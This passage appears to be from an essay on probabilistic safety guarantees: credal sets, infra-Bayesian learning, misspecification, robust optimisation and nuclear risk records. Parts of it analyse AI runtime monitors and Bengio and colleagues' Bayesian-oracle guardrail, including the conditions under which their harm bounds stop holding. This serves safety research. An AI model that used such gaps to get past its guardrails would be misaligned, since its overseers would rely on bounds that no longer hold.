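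The usual way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to every member separately, as in this example, but this can make a person abandon a good plan. Suppose that after the news you can either bet on the fair coin, winning £100 if it landed heads, or take £40 for certain. Before the news, the plan to bet in either case is worth £50 on average for every value of q. Once you hear whether the coins match, the bet's worst-case average is £0 whichever answer you get, so you take the £40. A runtime monitor that updated this way could trigger its fallback after every possible observation, even when the original plan was better under every distribution in its set.

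The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms in 1989 for choosing the option with the best worst-case average. In 1993 they described updating rules that account for what would have happened if the news had been different. In the coin example, once you hear that the coins match, you still count what your plan would have earned if they had differed. Betting in both cases is worth 50q + 50(1 − q), which is £50 for any q. Taking the £40 now, after planning to bet if the coins differed, is worth 20 + 50(1 − q), which falls to £20 when q is 1, so you keep to the bet.

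The rule works because a value of q that makes the bet bad after one piece of news makes it good after the other. Aryal and colleagues implement a version of the rule by storing, with each distribution, the value that earlier observations have already settled. If the set has only one distribution, that stored value is the same for every option and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

The guarantee then covers the whole plan, judged from the start. If the unknown coin always lands tails and you hear that the coins match, the bet is certain to lose. A verifier who must give the current probability of harm after the latest observation still has to report the whole range from 0 to 1.

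### Laws in place of environments

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel use these tools in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that they began publishing in 2020. According to *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, it is meant for learners whose hypotheses don't include the truth. An agent that is part of the world it models is normally in this situation, because the world is larger than the agent and a complete model of it wouldn't fit inside the agent.

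In standard reinforcement learning theory, a hypothesis is an environment, which gives the exact probability of every observation after every possible history. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a law, a function Λ that takes a policy π and returns a credal set Λ(π) of distributions over complete histories. For example, a law might cap the probability that machine A breaks down at 1 per cent for any day of use, and leave everything else open, including machine B and the weather. Because a law takes the whole policy as its input, it can also describe surroundings that react to the policy, such as human drivers who have learned what to expect from a self-driving car.

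Given a law, the agent chooses the policy with the lowest worst-case expected loss, which is called the minimax rule. The regret of a policy π under a law Λ measures how far it falls short of that:

Reg(π, Λ) = max over P in Λ(π) of E_P[L] − min over π′ of max over P in Λ(π′) of E_P[L]

Here L is the total loss, scaled so that a longer lifetime doesn't automatically increase it. If each day with a breakdown adds one unit of loss, the lowest worst-case loss under the law about machine A is 0.01 a day. An agent that always uses machine A therefore has zero regret, even if machine B never breaks down, because the law doesn't constrain B.

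The agent may not know which law holds. Suppose a second law gives the same guarantee for machine B and none for machine A. The agent can try both machines and abandon either as soon as its record clearly breaks the 1 per cent limit. If the agent runs for long enough, the loss from the trials becomes negligible under both laws. A class of laws is learnable if there is a family of policies for which the regret under every law in the class tends to zero as the agent gives more and more weight to the future. Infra-regret is the average regret under a prior over the laws. If the class is countable and learnable, and the prior gives every law some weight, the policies that minimise infra-regret learn the class.

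Some classes of environments aren't learnable. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes two environments in which the first move determines all later losses. In one, a certain first move leads to the lowest possible loss forever and any other leads to the highest. In the other, these outcomes are swapped, so no policy does well in both. An irreversible mistake of this kind is called a trap, and according to the post, neither classical theory nor infra-Bayesianism has a good account of how to act when there may be traps. This limits the use of learning guarantees for safety, because fatal accidents are traps.

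### Coarse laws that are true

Laws are attractive mainly because a simple one can be true of a complicated world. Suppose the machine has a thousand internal states of wear, each with its own daily fault probability between 0.001 and 0.01, and the agent can't represent any of them. It can still hold the law that a working machine fails each day with a probability in that range. Any fixed daily probability would be wrong because the true one changes with wear, but the law is correct and lets the agent conclude that the chance of a fault in 100 days is at most about 63 per cent.

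*Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* gives the general method for building a coarse model of a decision process. The method groups the states of the full process. For each group and action, it collects the distributions over the next group that the member states produce, along with all mixtures of those distributions. These sets define a coarse transition law that is a sound abstraction of the full process, so any upper limit on a policy's loss under this law also holds in the full process.

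A true law can still be vacuous, like the law that a fault has some probability between 0 and 1. A sceptic can object that a law tight enough to support good decisions may have to be almost as detailed as the full description that the agent couldn't hold. The machine is a favourable case because all thousand states have low fault rates. If one state had a daily fault probability of 0.5, the true range would extend to 0.5, and the upper bound on the chance of a fault within 100 days would be almost 100 per cent. The agent would then need a separate group for that badly worn state and some way to recognise it.

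### A bound on regret

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove how quickly an agent can learn in a setting of this kind. The agent goes through T episodes of H steps each, in a world with S states and A actions, and it sees which state it is in. A robust Markov decision process of that size describes the world, but the agent doesn't know which one. Nature can choose anything within the true process's sets and can react to everything that has happened so far. The result also requires that nature have at least one way to behave under which the expected reward for the rest of the episode never exceeds 1, whatever the agent does.

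Under these assumptions, there is an algorithm whose total regret is at most of the order

√(H² S³ A T),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the best reward that the agent could have guaranteed if it had known the true process. They avoid the more common comparison, with the best policy in hindsight, because earlier work found robust processes in which that kind of regret grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

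The algorithm predicts by simulating a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market's odds when they conflict with the hypothesis. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept conflicting with a true hypothesis, its bettor would eventually hold more than the total wealth, which is impossible, so the odds must come to agree with the hypothesis. Another bettor profits whenever the market overestimates the reward. The agent then chooses policies that either do well or help it tell the remaining hypotheses apart.

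With 10 steps, 10 states and 5 actions, the formula gives about 707 × √T. Regret in one episode can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous until about 500,000 episodes. The bound on average regret falls to 0.1 after about 50 million. The hidden constants could change these figures a great deal, but the growth with √T would remain. The bound also covers only the total regret over all episodes, so it doesn't rule out serious harm in the first one.

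### Objections

A common objection to credal sets is that somebody has to choose the set, just as a Bayesian has to choose a prior. A wrong set gives wrong guarantees. If the machine's true daily fault rate is 0.02, the chance of a fault in 100 days is about 87 per cent, well above the proved limit of 63 per cent. The reply is that a range is easier to support than a prior. An engineer who runs the machine for about 300 days without a fault can justify an upper limit of 0.01, because a higher true rate would produce such a run less than 5 per cent of the time. No similar test would show that every value in the range is equally likely. The engineer still has to report the remaining doubt about the range along with the result.

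Aryal and colleagues try to show the advantage of sets of probabilities with a choice between two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison starts out certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some choose badly. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the ranges would also choose the second machine, so the experiment is weak evidence for sets over priors.

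A second objection is that worst-case reasoning is too pessimistic. A stroke is always possible in the next few seconds, and an agent that expected the worst might never do anything. Proponents answer that the agent assumes the worst only about what its laws leave open. A law can cap the probability of a stroke at a low value, and the agent can learn that law and plan around it.

Another experiment by Aryal and colleagues measures how much reward this caution loses. The agents choose between two arms, one of which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the better arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probabilities, rather than a single one, for whether the world is risky. When 99 per cent of worlds were safe, its median regret was 39.6, which is what it would lose by pulling the poorer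 arm 99 times. A Bayesian agent with the right prior had a median regret of 0.4. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, both agents had a median regret of 9.6, while a Bayesian agent that wrongly believed 99 per cent were safe had a median regret of 609.6.

The last comparison depends on a very bad prior. The reported figures fit a one-in-a-hundred chance of the large loss, which would make the trapped arm about 9.6 units worse per pull than the other arm. In a safe world, the better arm is better by 0.4 units. So a Bayesian agent that knew which arm was which, and gave a risky world a probability above 4 per cent, would also avoid the arm that is better in safe worlds. The set protects against a prior as wrong as the one in the experiment, but a modestly cautious prior would too, and it would give up a similar amount in safe worlds.

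It may also seem odd to put a prior over laws after refusing to put probabilities on what happens under each one. Proponents say the prior is optional. The bound by Appel and Kosoy holds for every law in the class, and an agent could even use a set of priors. Where people do use a prior, it can give less weight to complicated laws, because no agent can learn arbitrarily complicated laws as fast as simple ones. The prior then expresses how much regret the designer will accept under each law, but the designer still has to defend that choice.

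Working with sets also takes a lot of computation. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and nobody knows whether an efficient one can match its √T growth in regret. Aryal and colleagues' agent handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing states, and they leave planning over several steps to future work. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the general guarantees proved so far for infra-Bayesian learners "pretty weak", though its author thinks the theory may be getting closer to the problem. Verification with fixed sets is easier. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* notes that if the sets are convex and rectangular, a computer can find the best worst-case policy in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the model. However, the model can be enormous,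 because the number of states multiplies with every variable an engineer adds.

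## When the true process is outside the model family

The guarantees that come with a set of probabilities, or with a prior over laws, depend on the true process being among the hypotheses the model can express. When it isn't, the situation is called misspecification, or non-realizability. According to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), statisticians are almost always in this situation to some degree. More data generally won't repair a wrong model, whereas the influence of a poor prior fades as data accumulate.

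### What more data does to a wrong model

Suppose a machine's true daily fault rate is 0.005, but the engineer considers only two rates, 0.001 and 0.02, and starts out thinking them equally likely. After 1,000 days with five faults, the odds by Bayes' rule are about 62 to 1 in favour of 0.001. After 5,000 days with 25 faults, they are about 900 million to 1. The engineer is now almost certain of a rate that is a fifth of the true rate, and puts the chance of a fault in the next 100 days at 9.5 per cent when it is really 39 per cent.

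The lower rate wins because it is closer to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution P and a hypothesis Q, this is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible observations and the logarithm is natural. (For a continuous quantity, an integral replaces the sum.) It is zero only if P and Q agree. Otherwise it gives the average weight of evidence, on a logarithmic scale, that one observation provides against Q and in favour of the truth. The divergence is about 0.0041 a day for the rate of 0.001 and 0.0082 for the rate of 0.02. The difference between them, again about 0.0041, adds up to 20.6 over 5,000 days, and e^20.6 is about 900 million.

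Maximum likelihood picks the member of a family that gives the data the highest probability. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982), Halbert White showed that when the family is wrong, the estimate still converges to the member with the smallest divergence from the true process, but the standard significance tests are invalid. For Bayesian updating, Kleijn and van der Vaart proved in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006) that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest divergence.

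Several hypotheses may tie for closest to the truth. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the posterior then need not converge. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only hypotheses allowed are that heads has probability 0.3 or 0.7, which are equally far from the truth. In 10,000 tosses, an excess of 100 heads over tails is ordinary, and it favours 0.7 by more than 10³⁶ to 1. If tails later pull ahead by the same margin, the posterior becomes just as certain of 0.3.

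Even when there is one closest hypothesis, the posterior can be too concentrated around it. Suppose an engineer measures a temperature many times with a thermometer whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, but believes the standard deviation is 1 degree. The engineer's 95 per cent interval will contain the true temperature only about 67 per cent of the time. That figure is the same for 10,000 measurements as for 100, because the interval and the typical error shrink at the same rate.

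### Right on average, wrong about the tails

Suppose a crane's daily peak load follows a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve whose tails fall off much more slowly than those of the normal curve. An engineer fits a normal curve to the loads. The cable breaks at a load five standard deviations above the mean.

The closest normal curve has the correct mean and variance, so it gives the right answer to many questions about ordinary days. But its probability of exceeding five standard deviations is about 3 in 10 million, or one day in about 9,500 years. The true probability is about 1.6 in 1,000, or one day in about 20 months, which is more than 5,000 times higher.

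A normal curve with a standard deviation about 1.7 times the true one would get this probability right. But it would fit the ordinary days badly, and a typical run of 100 readings favours the narrower curve by more than a hundred million to one. Learning therefore rejects the curve that gives the right probability for the cable, because the divergence averages over all the data, and nearly all the data come from ordinary days.

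The traditional remedy is to use a family with heavier tails, such as the Student-t. Jewson reports that in some regression problems even the Student-t's tails are too light to keep outliers from influencing the fit, and statisticians have proposed heavier ones. The engineer still has to decide how heavy the tails should be, mostly without observations from that far out. Another remedy is to add a term for the model's systematic error, as some engineers do with simulations.

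### A regression that picks the wrong model

Bayesian methods can go wrong even without heavy tails or outliers. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) gave a Bayesian method data in which an outcome depended on four inputs, plus some normal noise. The method could choose models with up to 50 inputs. Its only false assumption was that the noise was equally large everywhere. Half the data points were "easy", with every input and the outcome equal to zero and no noise. The noise in the other half was larger, which kept the overall variance the same.

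The family contained a member with the right four inputs and the right average error. When the noise was constant, the method performed very well. With the easy points, it favoured models with far too many inputs, predicted badly, and underestimated its errors. It eventually recovered, but much later when models could have up to 100 inputs than when the limit was 50. Grünwald and van Ommen think it would never recover if there were no limit, though their experiment can't prove this.

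The easy points do damage because a Bayesian predicts with an average over many models, and the average can imitate noise that varies from place to place even when no single model can. Uncertainty about the coefficients has no effect where all the inputs are zero, so the prediction is narrow there, but it widens the prediction elsewhere. The method can exploit this by keeping many useless inputs. Doing so assigns higher probability to the outcomes but ruins the estimate of how the outcome depends on the inputs.

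Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power w, usually between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihoodʷ

With w = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with w = 0 the data have no effect. In the thermometer example, w = ¼ counts each measurement as a quarter of one, which widens the interval just enough to restore 95 per cent coverage. That calculation uses the true size of the errors, which the engineer doesn't know, so she has to choose w from the data. Grünwald and van Ommen's algorithm, SafeBayes, tries a range of values of w from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and predicts every point with a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior based on the earlier points. It keeps the value with the smallest total loss.

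SafeBayes did almost as well as ordinary Bayes when the model was right, and far better when it was wrong. With the easy points, it needed about twice as much data to reach the same accuracy, as expected when half the points carry little information. This is good evidence that tempering can work, but Grünwald and van Ommen say they chose the setup to cause trouble, and that it is unclear how often real data behave like this. The convergence theorem for SafeBayes also assumes a limit on how much more probable one hypothesis can make an observation than another, and families of normal curves don't satisfy this.

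Tempering wouldn't solve the crane problem. It makes the engineer less sure which normal curve is best, but the curves are all still normal. With enough data, a tempered posterior with a fixed power also settles on the closest one. Jewson describes methods that replace the likelihood with a measure of fit that outliers affect less. These settle on a different member of the family, but not necessarily a more cautious one. A method that ignores extreme loads could make the estimate for the cable worse.

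### A ball around the data

Distributionally robust optimisation looks for the decision with the lowest worst-case expected loss over a set of distributions similar to the credal sets of the previous section. It does not require choosing a family of curves. The idea goes back to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of the newsvendor problem. In *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015), the set contains every distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the empirical distribution of the data. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

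Suppose every recorded run of a tank ended at 40 °C, and harm begins at 50 °C. If the Wasserstein ball has a radius of 0.1 degrees, the worst distribution in it moves 1 per cent of the probability up by 10 degrees. The worst-case chance of harm is therefore 1 per cent, although no run came close to 50 °C. A ball based on Kullback–Leibler divergence would be much less suitable. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that every distribution in it must put some probability on each exact value in the data, so it never contains the true distribution when that distribution is continuous.

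The radius has to be large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution with a chosen confidence, 1 − β. For N independent samples of m quantities, with N large and m not equal to 2, a sufficient radius is

ε = (log(c₁/β) / (c₂N))^(1/max(m, 2)).

Halving the radius of the ambiguity set takes four times as much data when there is one uncertain quantity and 1,024 times as much when there are ten. *Structured ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos, 2023) shows that the set shrinks faster as data accumulates if the quantities fall into groups that are independent of each other, but this adds an assumption that can be false.

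The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on how quickly the tails of the true distribution fall off, and the theorem requires the tails to fall off exponentially. The crane's loads don't satisfy this, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Even for light tails, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn find that the formula gives needlessly large balls, and they recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation or by resampling the data. That is sensible for making good decisions, but the theorem doesn't apply to a radius chosen this way.

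The guarantee also assumes that the future resembles the past. If someone fits a stronger heater after the last recorded run, the new distribution may be far outside the ball. For some kinds of harm, the worst-case expected damage is infinite at any radius, so the guarantee is useless. Suppose damage grows with the square of the temperature rise. The worst distribution can move a tiny probability, ε/ρ, by a huge distance ρ. This uses up the radius exactly and adds ερ to the expected damage, which grows without limit as ρ grows. A physical limit, such as the boiling point of water, makes the worst case finite, but the engineer has to know the limit and include it.

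### The Bayesian oracle

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail for AI systems that rejects an action if its chance of harm may be too high. The guardrail considers the theories of the world that are plausible given the data, and uses the highest chance of harm that any of them predicts. If one of these theories is correct, the true chance of harm can't be higher than that estimate. Going by what most of the theories predict wouldn't guarantee this, because the correct theory could be in the minority.

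The method ranks the theories by posterior probability and counts a theory as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Suppose four theories have posterior probabilities of 0.9, 0.09, 0.0099 and 0.0001, and predict a chance of harm from some action of 0.1, 2, 30 and 90 per cent respectively. With α = 0.001, the method keeps all but the last, so the bound is 30 per cent. With α = 0.00001, it keeps all four, and the bound is 90 per cent. The ordinary Bayesian average is about 0.6 per cent.

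The bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory).

The guarantee holds because data rarely lower the probability of the true theory by much. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. If the true theory's share is larger than α, it stays in the set, so the highest estimate of harm in the set is at least the true chance of harm. The data needn't be independent, and the agent's own choices may affect what it observes. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues have a simpler rule that needs no α, but it holds only after some unspecified amount of data.

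In one experiment, the guardrail screened the actions of an agent that repeatedly chose among ten slot machines. Ten hidden yes-or-no values determined the average payouts, so there were 1,024 theories, all equally likely at the start. If a payout exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the episode ended. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the ordinary Bayesian average.

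The guarantee is much weaker in that middle range. Each theory has a prior probability of 1/1,024, so a bound that holds with 95 per cent probability needs α below about 0.00005, and once α reaches 0.001 the theorem gives no guarantee. The limit also applies to each action separately, so the risk can build up over many actions. Bengio and colleagues note that an agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10 per cent chance of an explosion, has a 93 per cent chance of causing at least one.

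The experiment satisfies the premise by design, because the true theory is one of the 1,024. If the true theory isn't in the set, its prior probability is zero, and no positive α meets the condition. Bengio and colleagues remark that, for independent data, the posterior then concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence). The remaining bound covers the chance of harm according to the closest theory, and the crane example shows how uninformative that can be about the real chance.

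For the machine with two candidate rates and α = 0.001, the guardrail keeps the rate of 0.02 for roughly the first 1,700 days and bounds the chance of a fault in 100 days at 87 per cent. The true chance is 39 per cent, so this bound is too high but safe. As more data arrives, the evidence against the higher rate passes 1,000 to 1 and the guardrail drops that rate. The bound then falls to 9.5 per cent, which is unsound because it is below the true chance.

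Nobody should expect to write down a theory that is exactly right about the whole world, so requiring the true process to be in the model family is a serious limitation. Bengio and colleagues list it among their open problems and suggest bounds that need only partial explanations of the data. Infra-Bayesian laws are another attempt to address it.

A later proposal from some of the same researchers doesn't solve this problem. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a suitable training process is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically understates harm. Their guarantee is relative to the Bayesian posterior, which they say can itself be wrong because of misspecification, too little data or a bad prior. This guarantee of honest reporting would be useful even if the posterior were sometimes wrong, but it can't replace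 evidence that the posterior accounts for the relevant dangers.

### Detecting the misfit

Some misspecification is easy to detect. About 82 per cent of the crane's loads fall within one standard deviation of the mean, compared with 68 per cent for a normal distribution. A hundred readings would usually be enough to notice the difference.

*Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) gives a more general test, which compares two kinds of posterior. The ordinary posterior narrows to a single "least bad" setting of the parameters whether or not the model is right, while one built to predict well stays spread out if no single setting fits. The method simulates data from the fitted model to judge whether a misfit is larger than chance would produce. In simulations, the test detected misspecification more reliably with more data and less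 reliably when the model had many parameters. The formal version of the test was practical for small examples but not for the paper's main application, which infers the structure of the ground from seismic waves.

Large world models are hard to test for misfit because they have many parameters and take a lot of compute to simulate. Tests also can't detect a misfit that hasn't affected the data yet. If a crane's load follows a normal curve on 999 days out of 1,000 and jumps to a dangerous level on the remaining day, a hundred daily readings have about a 90 per cent chance of containing no jump.

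## Events the model has no variable for

A credal set or a Wasserstein ball for the heated tank contains only distributions over temperatures. Suppose the tank holds water at about 40 °C and supplies a shower. Legionella bacteria grow well at that temperature, and people who breathe in the spray can catch a fatal pneumonia. The model has variables for the temperature and the timer but none for bacteria, and widening the range of temperatures won't add one.

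With Legionella, the thermometer readings match the model perfectly while people fall ill, so a runtime monitor that compares temperatures with the model would detect nothing wrong. A missing variable differs from an unlikely value of a variable the model does have. In the model with three equally likely heating rates, one run in 19,683 reaches 47 °C, so an engineer who sees such a run has little reason to doubt the model. A missing variable also differs from a wrong law about the model's variables, such as the assumption that warming stops when the power does, because thermometer readings will reveal that mistake.

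The closed-world assumption, a term from database design, is that anything not listed is false. A traveller who finds no 3 a.m. train in the timetable concludes that none runs, which is reasonable because the railway decides which trains run. Probabilistic models make the same assumption, since the probabilities of the listed outcomes add up to 1, leaving none for any other outcome. In nuclear engineering, the standard definition of risk is a set of scenarios, each with a likelihood and a consequence. The National Academies report on the Fukushima accident notes that the definition requires this set to be "complete".

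A credal set over the known outcomes still assumes that no others are possible. Suppose the set includes every probability from 0 to 1 that the tank overheats, with the rest assigned to "the tank doesn't overheat". Every distribution in the set gives probability 0 to all events outside those two outcomes, so their upper probability is also 0. The engineer could count the illness under "doesn't overheat", but the specification would then treat it as safe.

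### Estimating what nobody has seen

Some estimates of how often a machine fails don't need a list of causes. If it fails in each trial with probability p, for whatever reason, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is about 5 per cent when p is 3/n, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. After n trials without a failure, an engineer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that p is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

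Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car with a million trouble-free miles probably fails less than once per million miles. By the rule of three, that record gives an upper limit of three failures per million miles at 95 per cent confidence. The confidence that the rate is below one per million is only 63 per cent.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that the probability of failure stays the same, and that somebody notices every failure. With Legionella, the last assumption can easily be false. The illness takes days to appear, and a doctor may not connect it with the shower, so the tank's record would show no failure.

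Another estimate of how often new types of hazard will appear uses the hazards already seen. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If safety staff log every hazard in 10,000 operating hours and 12 types appear exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is that 12 new types will appear per 10,000 hours, or about one every 830 hours.

If a type of hazard occurs at a steady rate of r per hour, the chance of not seeing it in T hours is e^(−rT), and the chance of seeing it exactly once is rT times that. Summed over all types, the expected number seen exactly once is therefore T times the expected combined rate of the types not seen at all. Dividing the 12 types seen exactly once by 10,000 hours estimates the combined rate of all the types still unseen.

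The 12 is partly a matter of luck. It is consistent with a long-run average of about 6 to 21, which puts the time to the next new type at roughly 480 to 1,600 hours. The estimate also assumes that hazards occur independently and at steady rates, so a software update or a move to another city can make it useless. It also depends on how finely the staff sort hazards. If they treat every incident as its own type, every incident will look new.

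The Good–Turing estimate also doesn't measure how severe the next hazard will be. A fatal hazard that occurs once in a million hours has only a 1 per cent chance of appearing in 10,000 hours. If it were the only hazard left to find, the estimate would almost certainly be zero.

### Making room for new possibilities

In 1970, the philosopher Abner Shimony discussed the catch-all hypothesis that none of the theories anyone has named is true. Giving it some probability leaves room for new ideas.

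Suppose an engineer thinks that in a given year there is a 2 per cent chance the tank's timer will stick, a 1 per cent chance somebody will fit the wrong heater, and otherwise nothing will go wrong. She sets aside 5 per cent for a catch-all and scales the other figures down to fit. If she counts the whole catch-all as harm, the chance of harm is at most 7.85 per cent. When she hears about Legionella and gives it 4 per cent, she takes this from the catch-all, which falls to 1 per cent, so the maximum stays at 7.85 per cent.

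Learning from data is harder, because "something else" doesn't predict anything. In the previous section's example, 25 faults in 5,000 days made the engineer almost certain of a wrong rate, 0.001. She can add a very vague alternative, on which every number of faults from 0 to 5,000 is equally likely. The 25 faults are about 1.6 million times more probable under this alternative than under the rate of 0.001, so even if the alternative started with a probability of one in a thousand, it would end up far more probable than that rate. She can add this alternative because the number of faults is already a variable in the model, but she can't make even a vague prediction about Legionella until she thinks of counting sick people.

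The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø described in 2013 how beliefs might change when a person has set nothing aside. Under their rule, reverse Bayesianism, the relative probabilities of the old possibilities stay the same when a new one appears. For any two old possibilities A and B,

P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B).

Unlike ordinary Bayesian updating, which rules possibilities out and scales up the rest in proportion, this rule adds a possibility and scales the others down in proportion. If the engineer has no catch-all and assigns Legionella a probability of 4 per cent, the probability of the sticking timer falls to 1.92 per cent and that of the wrong heater to 0.96 per cent, so the timer is still twice as likely. Her total probability of harm rises from 3 to 6.88 per cent. A proof that this probability was at most 3 per cent would have been correct within her old model,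 but she would no longer believe its conclusion.

The rule gives no way to work out the 4 per cent. It also seems wrong when a new idea bears more on one old possibility than another. If the engineer realises for the first time that steam could corrode the timer's contacts, she should raise the probability of a sticking timer relative to that of a wrong heater.

### Predicted and observed reactor accidents

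Nuclear engineers have predicted accident frequencies for decades, and their record is some of the best evidence on how much a careful model leaves out. In their method, called probabilistic risk assessment, analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a power cut or a burst pipe, and trace the further failures that would let the reactor's core overheat and melt. They then combine estimated component failure rates into a core-damage frequency, the expected number of such accidents per reactor per year.

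The predictions are low mainly because several safety systems have to fail together. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, describes a 1966 General Electric assessment that put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million per year. It assumed that each of three major subsystems would fail once in a hundred years and multiplied the three probabilities, which is correct only if the failures are independent.

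In March 2011, a tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Raju calculates that if each generator independently had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, the chance of 12 failing together would be about one in 100 billion per year. This accident wasn't as far outside the plant's models as Legionella is outside the tank's model, because the plant's designers knew about tsunamis and had allowed for smaller ones. A variable for the height of the sea would have been enough to represent what happened, but it was difficult to give large waves a realistic probability.

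In *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) call the risk from whatever a model omits "completeness uncertainty". Some omissions are known, such as when a plant has no earthquake model or its analysts leave out accidents during shutdown. For these, the guidance lets analysts use a bounding calculation to show that the missing part would add little risk. They can't do this for a failure nobody has recognised, so the guidance leaves unknown omissions to other measures, such as safety margins.

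Several researchers have compared the predictions with the accident record. Raju counts eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012, or about one per 1,900 reactor-years. The companies offering new reactors to India claimed between 1 and 7 per 10 million reactor-years. Raju concludes that the record almost certainly rules out such low rates, even if safety standards had improved exponentially over time. But two of the three designs on offer, the EPR and the AP1000, hadn't begun operating by 2012. The record is therefore a strong reason to distrust the method behind the companies' figures, but weaker evidence about those reactors.

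Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, use a stricter count of five: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima. New plants are usually required to have a core-damage frequency of at most 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, which predicts an average of 0.15 accidents in 15,000 reactor-years. The limit for old plants is 1 in 10,000, which predicts 1.5. At that rate, the chance of five or more accidents is about 2 per cent. If Fukushima counts as one accident because the same tsunami hit all three reactors, the total falls to three, and the chance of three or more is about 19 per cent. The record is therefore clearly inconsistent with an average of 1 in 100,000 for past reactors, but whether it is inconsistent with 1 in 10,000 depends on whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three.

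Wheatley and colleagues also use precursors, events that would have damaged a core if more had gone wrong. They estimate the chance that each precursor would have led to core damage, add these up and divide by the years of operation. For US reactors since 1980, this gives about 6 in 100,000 per year of operation, roughly in line with current risk models. This is encouraging, but the chances assigned to the precursors come from the same kind of model, so both estimates can miss the same accident. Wheatley and colleagues, citing NRC staff, report that the agency's models missed 30 per cent of US precursors between 2000 and 2010.

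These surprises can improve the models. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), reviewers screen 100 to 200 event reports a year, reject about 85 per cent, and analyse the rest for lessons such as unmodelled interactions between components. The models' results still depend heavily on analysts' choices. Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?*, found that predicted core-damage frequencies for Japanese reactors average about a tenth of those for broadly similar American ones. They attribute much of the gap to modelling practice and warn against treating low figures as direct measures of safety.

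Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, add a catch-all to the model itself. They put an event called "unknown failure causes" next to the known ones and estimate its probability from a belief about the total. If P_T is the total probability of failure and P_K the probability from known causes, and the known and unknown causes are independent, the unknown part is

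P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K).

Launch vehicles have historically failed at least once in about 200 launches. If the known causes of failure for a new rocket add up to a risk of 1 in 2,000 per launch, but the total risk is really 1 in 200, then unknown causes account for about nine-tenths of it. Early risk assessments of NASA's space shuttle likewise identified only a small fraction of the risk that later became apparent.

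Everett and Dezfuli argue that someone with no belief about the total has no grounds for suspecting unknown causes. This seems too strong, because a person can have good reason to expect surprises from a new kind of machine without being able to quantify them. The formula is most useful for rockets and reactors, where similar earlier systems have a track record.

### Unknown scenarios on the road

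The automotive standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing in the car is broken, for example when low sun dazzles a camera. It sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers handle the known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive, and they look for unknown ones through road tests and simulation. The aim is to make the remaining risk acceptably small, and developers do not have to prove that no unknown hazards remain.

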